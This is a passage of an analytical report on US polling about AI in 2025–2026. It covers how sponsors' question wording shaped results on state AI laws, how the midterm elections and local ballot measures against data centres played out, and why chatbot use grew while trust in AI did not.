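Polls that let people hear both sides are expensive and rare. Campaigners mostly show legislators ordinary online surveys, often paid for by an organisation with a stake in the result.

### Who pays for polls about AI

Some poll sponsors are worried about extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* that it educates policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, and that a sister organisation builds support for specific policies. In February 2026 the institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Georgia, Maine and Michigan, and presented the results as the views of "battleground voters". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, hired the consultancy Bryson Gillette in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's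 next poll, *AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), covered 1,004 likely voters from online panels.

Other sponsors want to curb the technology industry's power. Demand Progress hired the firm Tavern Research, and the Tech Oversight Project hired Morning Consult. Data for Progress runs its own polls. The consumer group Public Citizen collects results for campaigners, and its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) combines figures from the AI Policy Institute and Data for Progress with independent ones from Quinnipiac.

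Critics of the industry aren't all progressives. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, uses YouGov for polling. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, hired the pollster Echelon Insights. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, paid for the poll that Jones (2026) described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

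TechNet, which represents technology executives and wants a single national AI policy, hired Morning Consult a month before the Tech Oversight Project did, so the choice of pollster doesn't show which side a result will favour. A good firm can improve the sampling, but clients often want their own language in the questions. In *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, a pollster describes trying to talk clients out of this and not always having enough leverage to refuse.

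### Blue Rose and its critics

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) is a set of slides from a firm that tests which messages win support for Democrats. It draws on online surveys of 2,716 to 8,559 people, conducted from December 2025 to March 2026. Blue Rose argued that voters see AI and the rising cost of living as "one unified threat" from a system rigged for the elite. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, replied the same month in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling the slides a Democratic messaging document built on leading questions.

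ITIF's best example is a question about the government's priorities. Given two options, 58% of respondents chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. Another 20% chose incentives for companies to keep innovating and beat the rest of the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. The remaining 22% were unsure. ITIF objected that the question assumes workers can gain only at companies' expense. The options are also unbalanced, since few respondents would mind lower profits for technology companies and many would mind lost jobs.

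But Blue Rose also asked a fairer question, which ITIF did not discuss. It let people say that the government should not intervene when AI eliminates jobs, and 15% chose that answer. 54% wanted the government to create good jobs, and 17% wanted it to give people money directly. In total, 71% of respondents and 64% of Trump voters favoured some kind of help. The 58% figure deserves little weight, but the fairer question supports the finding that most people want the government to help displaced workers.

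ITIF's claim that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy is weaker. The phrases it quotes come from Blue Rose's summary for readers, not from a question. Blue Rose did ask whether things in America were rigged for the elite or mostly fair for everyone, and 64% chose rigged. But it asked that in December, and the questions about jobs and AI came from separate surveys in March. Blue Rose didn't publish the order of its questions, so something else in the March surveys could have influenced the answers.

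ITIF is right that Blue Rose merged general discontent with worry about AI. None of the published questions asked whether people connect AI with the cost of living, so the "one unified threat" is Blue Rose's interpretation. One pair of answers also suggests that mentioning AI inflates worry. Blue Rose found that 52% were concerned about someone in their family losing a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about someone losing one *because of AI*, even though anyone worried about the second should also be worried about the first.

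ITIF also accused Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and burying its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. Both findings are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF left out the slide's finding that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

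The last objection concerns an advertisement that Blue Rose presented as effective messaging. Its script says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and the slides give no source. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected labour force participation to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. ITIF is right to call the claim baseless. However, Blue Rose was testing how the advertisement affected support for Democrats, and nothing in the slides suggests that people saw it before answering the other questions.

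The Economic Security Project soon cited the 58% figure in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* as the share who think helping displaced workers should be the government's "top priority". Respondents had only picked the more important of two priorities.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of federal preemption. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reported that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the provision. The group's founder, James Steyer, cited the poll as one of three reasons the Senate should remove it.

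The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, but it is unclear how much the polls contributed. Senators had also heard from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The ban would have taken away some of these officials' powers.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and both sides published polls within days. President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December, which prompted another poll.

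| Sponsor and fieldwork, late 2025 | What people chose between | For state laws | For national policy or a block on states | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, by Morning Consult | 50 states mandating their own policies, or a single national policy | 29% | 71% | not offered |
| Demand Progress, by Tavern Research | States should or should not be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
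| Institute for Family Studies, by YouGov | Opposing or supporting a block on state rules in a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Tech Oversight Project, by Morning Consult | States able to pass laws for local needs, or prohibited to spare companies a patchwork | 57% | 24% | 18% |

Morning Consult's two polls covered registered voters with almost the same mix of parties and past votes, so the samples can't explain why the results point in opposite directions. The TechNet poll didn't include a question about blocking state rules. A voter who wants national rules that states can add to would probably have chosen "a single national policy". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) suggests that most voters want such rules, with 53% favoring a minimum federal standard with room for further state rules and 34% favoring one national standard with no additions.

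Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI. TechNet's respondents seem to have had similar views, since 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could still let states address their residents' concerns. Neither side's headline describes this shared role, which was the most popular position.

The Tech Oversight Project's question was also slanted. It opened with the claim that Trump's order "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. According to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), the order directed officials to propose a national framework to Congress, a less immediate step. Naming an unpopular president may also have pushed some people towards siding with the states.

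Demand Progress' poll shows how much such a cue might matter. In one question, 47% of Democrats said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. The share was 61% when Demand Progress described the bill as coming mainly from Trump and some Republicans and asked about voters' own Democratic member. The questions also offered different answers, so the cue may not account for the whole rise. Demand Progress published the 61% figure while urging Democratic leaders in Congress to fight the bill.

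TechNet's publicity also made one result look broader than it was. Its questionnaire asked whether state and local authorities lacked the expertise to identify security weaknesses and should not set "national security standards" for AI, and 68% agreed. TechNet's *New Poll* omitted "national" and reported that 68% thought states should not set "security standards". Someone could agree with the original statement and still want a state to make chatbots safer for children.

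*Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) is a YouGov poll of 14,928 adults, run on 26 November without an outside sponsor. The answers were 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30%. If these are in YouGov's usual order, 34% supported blocking state laws, 36% opposed it and 30% were not sure. YouGov's poll for the Institute for Family Studies the same month found a much wider gap, 57% to 19%.

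Part of the gap is probably because people may object to attaching an unrelated measure to the military spending bill. That can't explain all of it, because the institute had found 55% against and 18% in favour in June, when the proposal was the ten-year ban. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, gives the June sample as 763 people who had voted in 2024, and voters may be readier than other adults to take a side.

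The two camps also disagree about whom the public trusts. Public Citizen reports that voters in the Echelon Insights poll trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But in early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that far more people wanted the federal government than the states to take the lead. Public Citizen's summary also mentions "politicians in Congress", who are easier to distrust than "the federal government". People can also trust their state more and still think a national problem needs a national regulator.

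The argument continued into the 2026 election year. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described a planned advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation, run by an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). When Leading the Future endorsed several Democrats in April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged the candidates to disavow the endorsement and said voters backed state AI laws by two to one. The project's December poll supports that ratio, but YouGov's own question does not.

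### Does the sponsor change the number?

On most topics, commissioned polls have come out close to independent ones.

| View | Commissioned poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 52% (Pew, June 2026) |
| AI will reduce jobs | 69% (Tech Oversight Project, December 2025) | 70% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) |
| Government regulates AI too little, or will | 68% (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 65% (Annenberg, February–March 2026) |
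| AI is moving too fast | 57% (Blue Rose Research, January 2026) | 63% (Pew, 2026) |
| AI should pass safety tests before release | 71% (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 78% (University of Maryland, 2026) |

The samples and wordings differ, so small gaps mean little, but sponsors who want the public alarmed did not consistently get more alarming answers. The Human Artistry Campaign's finding that safeguards are more popular than beating China also agrees with AP-NORC's independent poll. Averages can still hide the kind of error to expect from an opt-in sample like the AI Policy Institute's. In its poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were mainly concerned, while Pew found 55% among adults under 30 in the same month.

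TechNet's figure for optimism is an exception. TechNet found that 55% of voters were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives, while only 34% of adults told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. Opinion may have soured a little between the two polls, but TechNet's scale ran from "very optimistic" to "not at all optimistic", with no option for people who expected harm. Most of the 55% chose "somewhat optimistic".

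Sponsors thus seem to affect poll results mainly through the questions they choose, especially on subjects such as preemption that few people have considered. The comparison leaves out any results that sponsors disliked and chose not to publish.

### What officials think

Local officials became more worried about AI at about the same time as the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, which halved the gap between the parties. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

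Pew's measure of public concern had also jumped by summer 2023. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of the public supported regulation that slows AI, close to the officials' 74% on a simpler question. Among officials, as among the public, the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do.

Officials and the public disagreed more about a universal basic income. Among officials, 58% opposed it and 24% thought it would benefit the country, while 76% favoured retraining. In Karger and colleagues' study, the public supported both policies. But people who support several policies may still prefer one, and the public's views might be closer to the officials' if it had to choose. Voters surveyed by Blue Rose preferred job creation to direct payments by 54% to 17%.

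In Hatz and colleagues' survey, 52% of officials also said they were not adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were. These results date from the start of the chatbot boom, and officials have had more than three years of AI news since.

*How new issues become polarized* combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI bills. It found a similar consensus among legislators in the early years, with broad support in both parties even for more controversial kinds of regulation.

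In a newer survey of federal policymakers by the consultancy Penta Group, which Axios reported in *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), about six in ten used AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. At about the same time, Annenberg found that 22% of adults used it almost every day. Among the public, heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (34% versus 46%) and more likely to think the government had regulated it about the right amount (34% versus 18%).

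If policymakers resemble other heavy users, they may be somewhat more relaxed about AI than their constituents. Heavy use alone would not make them oppose regulation, though, because 60% of the heavy users still thought the government had done too little.

### What legislators say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that contained terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. The model's judgments of relevance matched a person's in 97.8% of the 538 speeches that both classified.

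In early 2026, AI came up in 1.7% of speeches, and in connection with work in about one speech in 175. When legislators proposed a response, 55% of the mentions concerned investment and wider adoption, 22% regulation or restriction, 21% training, and only 2% compensation such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

The parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as a threat to workers. Among speeches with a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80 to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties described it as an opportunity. The radical right's optimism is striking because earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for such parties. Governing parties were also more optimistic than opposition parties, perhaps because they are responsible for the economy.

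These speeches are much more hopeful than public opinion. In nearly every country Pew surveyed in 2026, more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to increase them. American legislators' speeches leaned strongly towards opportunity, although most Americans expected fewer jobs. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since a minister announcing an investment plan has little reason to dwell on job losses. The sample includes British MPs' speeches in the Commons, but speeches are a poor guide to what MPs privately believe.

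### Do officials know what the public wants?

None of these surveys asked officials to estimate public opinion, so they can't show whether officials judge it correctly. The available evidence instead compares what voters want with what legislators do. In *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation drew on surveys of nearly 20,000 adults in 11 states and 28 competitive congressional districts and concluded that the public agrees on more than Congress does.

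In one of those districts, Colorado's 8th, 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported a new federal agency for AI, and the same shares wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before release, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). Each district sample had 400 to 592 people, so the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. Congress has not created such an agency or required such a test.

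Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in 2026 after businesses and several state leaders criticised it. The survey covered federal proposals, so it doesn't show whether voters wanted the state law changed.

A gap between public opinion and legislation is weak evidence that officials misread their voters, since a member of Congress may vote against an AI rule knowing that most constituents want it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties felt pressure from well-funded AI groups as well as from worried voters.

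## Does concern about AI affect how people vote?

Voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of all voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. The figures are rounded, so the real difference between the two groups may be close to zero.

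Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks people treat the danger as theoretical as long as they see no effects in their own lives. Consistent with this, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real, as it did over abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

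### How the question changes AI's rank

AI looks far more important when voters rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote that autumn. But AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%.

Very few voters choose AI when they have to pick a single issue. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. After the election, AI ranked last, at 1%, on the Republican polling firm Cygnal's list of what had driven people's votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

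| Poll, 2026 | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, autumn | Rated 16 issues one at a time | 44% called AI very important |
| The Argument, May–June | Picked their top two issues | 6% picked AI |
| NBC News, October | Picked the country's most important issue | 3% picked AI data centres |
| Cygnal, November | Picked what drove their vote | 1% picked AI |

The same voters could give all these answers. If everyone ranked living costs first, health care second and AI third, all of them might call AI a "very important" issue, but none would name it when asked for their top two.

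People answer Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the country in their own words, so they can name only issues that come to mind. A woman who fears losing her job to AI may say "jobs", and a man angry about a data centre may say "electricity prices". A list reminds people of AI, which probably helps a newer issue, although it also reminds them of every older one. AI's share on an open question therefore isn't comparable with its share on a list, even if the polls ran in the same week.

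### What voters told exit pollsters

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters called them a major factor, but adds that they were not the most crucial issue.

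Voters can call many issues major factors, so the rating alone shows little about how much any one issue affects their vote. About nine in ten voters told CBS News that corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of living costs. If the two broadcasters' figures describe the same electorate, at most one voter in ten rated data centres as crucial or major without giving living costs the same rating, and at least 36% gave that rating to data centres, corruption and living costs.

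The issues differ more in how many voters called them crucial to their vote. CBS News found that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said this about the cost of living, while 23% of all voters said it about data centres. That is still a large share for an issue that barely existed a year earlier.

It is unclear how much of the 23% concerned AI itself. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the question as covering both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Views on the two are related, however. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one.

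Polls about hypothetical candidates suggest a much bigger effect on votes. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents to a September Quinnipiac University poll said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But the question gave only the candidate's position on AI, and real candidates also have a party, a record and views on abortion and taxes. Voters may care more about AI when they judge what the winners should do. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, Mills reports, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

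### Local votes on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without choosing a party. The political site TPM (2026) reported that voters approved limits on construction in 40 of 41 cases. More precisely, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers, as Mills explains. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms the 40 of 41 figure after a full count. Other trackers list up to 47 measures, with equally one-sided results.

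The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. The rule covered other industries too, so the result doesn't necessarily mean voters welcomed data centres.

Many of the measures were narrower than a ban. The most common type in the Midwest limited how much electricity a site could draw, typically to 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. Others paused approvals for 180 days. All 18 Ohio communities that voted chose limits, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). In Sunbury, 79% of voters supported a ban on large facilities, and in Perry, 87% supported restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Projects that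 already have permits will mostly go ahead.

These votes came from a small and unusual part of the country. The campaigning media group More Perfect Union counted 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions, as Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. The total is well under 1% of the votes in an American midterm, and measures tend to reach the ballot where developers have proposed a project and opponents have organised. Even so, almost the same share of voters nationally, 76%, told NBC's exit pollsters they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

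Piqua, Ohio, is the clearest case of politicians losing their jobs over data centres. Its commissioners approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. A year later voters banned data centres by two to one and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, WOWO reports. A recall is a vote on one official's conduct, so party loyalty and the national economy had less influence there than in a race for Congress.

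### Power bills or AI?

In two surveys that recorded people's reasons for opposing data centres, few opponents gave a reason that concerned AI itself. A group of academic researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026, and 65% opposed data centres in their communities and explained why in their own words, according to TPM's article. In early September, the New York Times and Siena University surveyed 1,503 likely voters and found that 61% opposed building data centres for AI in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

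| Concern | Academic survey | Times/Siena |
|---|---|---|
| Water or the environment | 28% | 32% |
| Quality of life, or effects on local communities | 15% | 21% |
| Distrust or dislike of AI or its industry | 13% | 18% |
| Utility bills | 10% | not listed |
| AI regulation | not listed | 10% |
| Local economies and jobs | not listed | 9% |

If the categories don't overlap, 28% of the Times/Siena respondents raised AI or its regulation, nearly as many as raised water and the environment. But distrust of an industry covers much more than fear of catastrophe. The article gives one example close to a safety argument, from a person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment.

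Energy bills may matter more than the 10% figure suggests. In Ohio, people in several communities told WVXU that they were already making hard choices about money and feared having to cut more if electricity costs kept rising. The earlier Politico poll also found that support for a local data centre falls if it adds to household energy bills.

Other evidence suggests that feelings about AI affect how people see data centres. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told Newsweek that people in focus groups called them "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix persuaded few of them, since those services already worked. For about a fifth of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the objection to a local data centre seemed to depend on whether the government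 had rules for AI.

Concerns about electricity, water and noise therefore explain much of the opposition to data centres, and general unease about AI explains a smaller part. None of these surveys found that people voted against data centres to prevent a loss of control over AI, although banning data centres would be one way to slow AI development.

### Did the issue win votes for Democrats?

Democrats who campaigned against data centres won several important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a temporary stop to data centre construction and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. The new Democratic governors of Georgia and Ohio had also promised temporary stops, according to Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest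 Takeaway* (2026).

The academic researchers whose survey TPM published suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party. In the survey, 48% of people who opposed local data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican.

Party alone could produce most of that lead. The survey found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres. A YouGov/Economist poll put the Democratic share of voting intentions nationally at 53% in May and 55% in October, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Among 100 voters, 55 of them Democrats and 45 Republicans, about 42 Democrats and 23 Republicans would oppose data centres, so Democrats would make up 64% of the opponents even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Starting from May's 53% gives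 62%. The calculation is rough because it leaves out independents and combines two polls, but the result is close to the 66% the researchers found.

The researchers found that the link remained after they adjusted for party, ideology and demographic traits, though they did not publish its size. The adjustment only accounts for differences that the survey measured. Anger about prices, for example, could lead someone both to oppose a data centre and to vote against the party in power. People's politics could also shape their views of data centres. Trump said that towns refusing data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and Democrats who dislike him may have formed their view of data centres partly in response. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported a July Politico poll that fits this explanation, in which opposition had grown faster among Democrats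 than among Republicans.

Republican voters provide the best evidence against a large effect. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans told exit pollsters they opposed a local data centre, yet they predominantly voted Republican. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) reports that about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If the same share of Republican voters did, at least about 89% of those opponents must have stuck with their party. Other Republican opponents may have stayed at home, as more Republicans than Democrats did this year. The issue could have changed more votes among independents, who had weaker party ties and about 76% of whom opposed a local data centre.

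Economic discontent and dislike of Trump are strong rival explanations. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters told CBS News that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, about seven in ten voters under 30 chose the Democrat for the House, and about six in ten said opposing Trump was one reason for their vote, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Young adults have also become more negative about AI, so a pollster could easily misattribute their support for Democrats to concern about AI.

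Several findings that seem to isolate the effect of data centres on voting are weaker than they look. In YouGov/Economist polling, the share of people living within about a mile of a data centre who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% in October, compared with a two-point rise nationally. But few people in a national sample live that close. If there were 150 of them in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points, more than the seven-point rise.

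The advocacy group Climate Power cited a post-election survey by Hart Research in which voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres. The group said neither party had led on the issue in August. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had paid for $234 million of the $311 million of advertisements mentioning data centres. Those advertisements may have persuaded people, or may have shown Democratic voters which position their party held. Reason notes that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with little to set them apart. Abbott, for example, had announced a halt to new permits. Another possible reason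 is that candidates in harder races may have been more willing to try the issue.

Brown won Ohio by 4.9 points, so an issue would have had to switch about one voter in 40 from Husted to Brown to account for the whole margin. Nationally, only 3% named AI data centres as the top issue. If the share was the same in Ohio, nearly all of them would have had to switch from Husted. The share may have been higher there, because developers have more than 200 data centres planned or under construction in the state. Data centres may also have lost Husted votes among people who named living costs as their top issue, through anger about electricity prices. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute found 55% of Ohio adults opposed to local data centres, cautioned against assuming that this opposition led directly to the result.

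State elections a year earlier show that it is hard to predict which party gains from higher electricity bills. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, pointed to data centres as a factor in Democratic victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, although no exit poll had asked about them. CBS News (2025) found that New Jersey voters who called electricity a major problem favoured the Republican candidate for governor. New Jersey had a Democratic governor at the time, while Republicans governed Ohio, Texas and Georgia in 2026. In each case, people may simply have blamed whoever was in charge.

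### Campaign money and local organising

Both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the midterms. The main opponent of Leading the Future, the industry-backed group that wants federal instead of state rules, is Public First, an American campaign group that shares its name with the British research company behind Politico's polls and supports stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

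| Group | Spending | Candidates backed for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

*Two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided when the report appeared.*

These success rates mostly reflect how each group chose its candidates. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarises WIRED's reporting that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and that it lost most of its competitive races. Its most expensive general-election defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The group and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham. But several Republicans backed by Public First's side also lost, so the national swing to Democrats explains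 much of the pattern.

Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, two of the winning candidates Public First backed, had written prominent AI laws. Rutinel made AI regulation central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th district, one of the places where the University of Maryland had found that majorities of both parties favoured a federal AI agency.

Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost the most direct contest over AI policy, a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Majority support for AI rules was not enough for him to win, though voters may simply have preferred a rival candidate.

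Election results are weak evidence of public opinion on AI when the advertisements avoid the subject. An early Leading the Future advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly but referred to "promoting American technology investment" (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections after concentrating on primaries.

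The donations do not measure public concern either. Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

Signing a petition or joining a local group takes more effort than answering a poll, and ordinary people have done both over data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of November's ballot measures on data centres. In October, at least 268 local groups in 37 states were organising more than 300,000 people, according to a website that tracks the opposition. If that figure is right, it is about one American adult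 in 900. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 ballot measure that would amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts.

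## Why do people use a technology they distrust?

About half of American adults now use chatbots, including many who expect AI to do more harm than good. Using one takes almost no effort, unlike campaigning against a data centre, which few Americans do.

### Use has grown and trust has not

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether they had used AI tools for each of eight activities, some of which it had also asked about in April 2025.

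| Activity | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics they were curious about | 37% | 51% |
| Writing something for them | not given | 28% |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Analysing data | 17% | 27% |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
| Medical advice | not given | 20% |
| Personal advice | not given | 15% |
| Companionship | not given | 5% |
| Had never used AI tools (volunteered answer) | 33% | 27% |

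Every change except the one for school or work projects is too large to be due to chance. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and trust in AI's output did not change. In March, 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least a quarter of adults must have used AI for research without trusting it most of the time. At least 24% had used AI and expected it to do more harm than good, which is more than a third of AI users.

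Pew's surveys also show chatbot use rising without a rise in trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in summer 2024, and that 24% used them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Yet 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024, according to toplines from Pew Research Center (2026). The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%.

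People's view of what AI can do has improved a little. Gallup found that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys, but the share who think so fell by seven points for driving a car and by five for medical advice.

Estimates of AI use at work range from 32% to 52%, mostly because the questions count different things. In Quinnipiac's survey, 32% of employed people said they were using AI to help them do their job. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, which surveys adults aged 18 to 64, found that 45.2% used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% in November 2025 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Gallup's 52%, for the second quarter of 2026, includes people who use AI only occasionally. The share using it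 at least a few times a week was 30%, close to Quinnipiac's figure (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). By August, according to Gallup, 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week, and 16% used it every day.

By contrast, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people reported using AI less often. The Center asked how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Between spring and summer 2026, the share answering "almost every day" fell from 22% to 16%, and the share answering "never" rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, and most respondents took both surveys. The school holidays may explain some of the drop, but near-daily use fell in every age group, including people over 65. Since daily use at work did not fall in Gallup's figures, any real drop was probably in use at home.

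### Private benefits and shared costs

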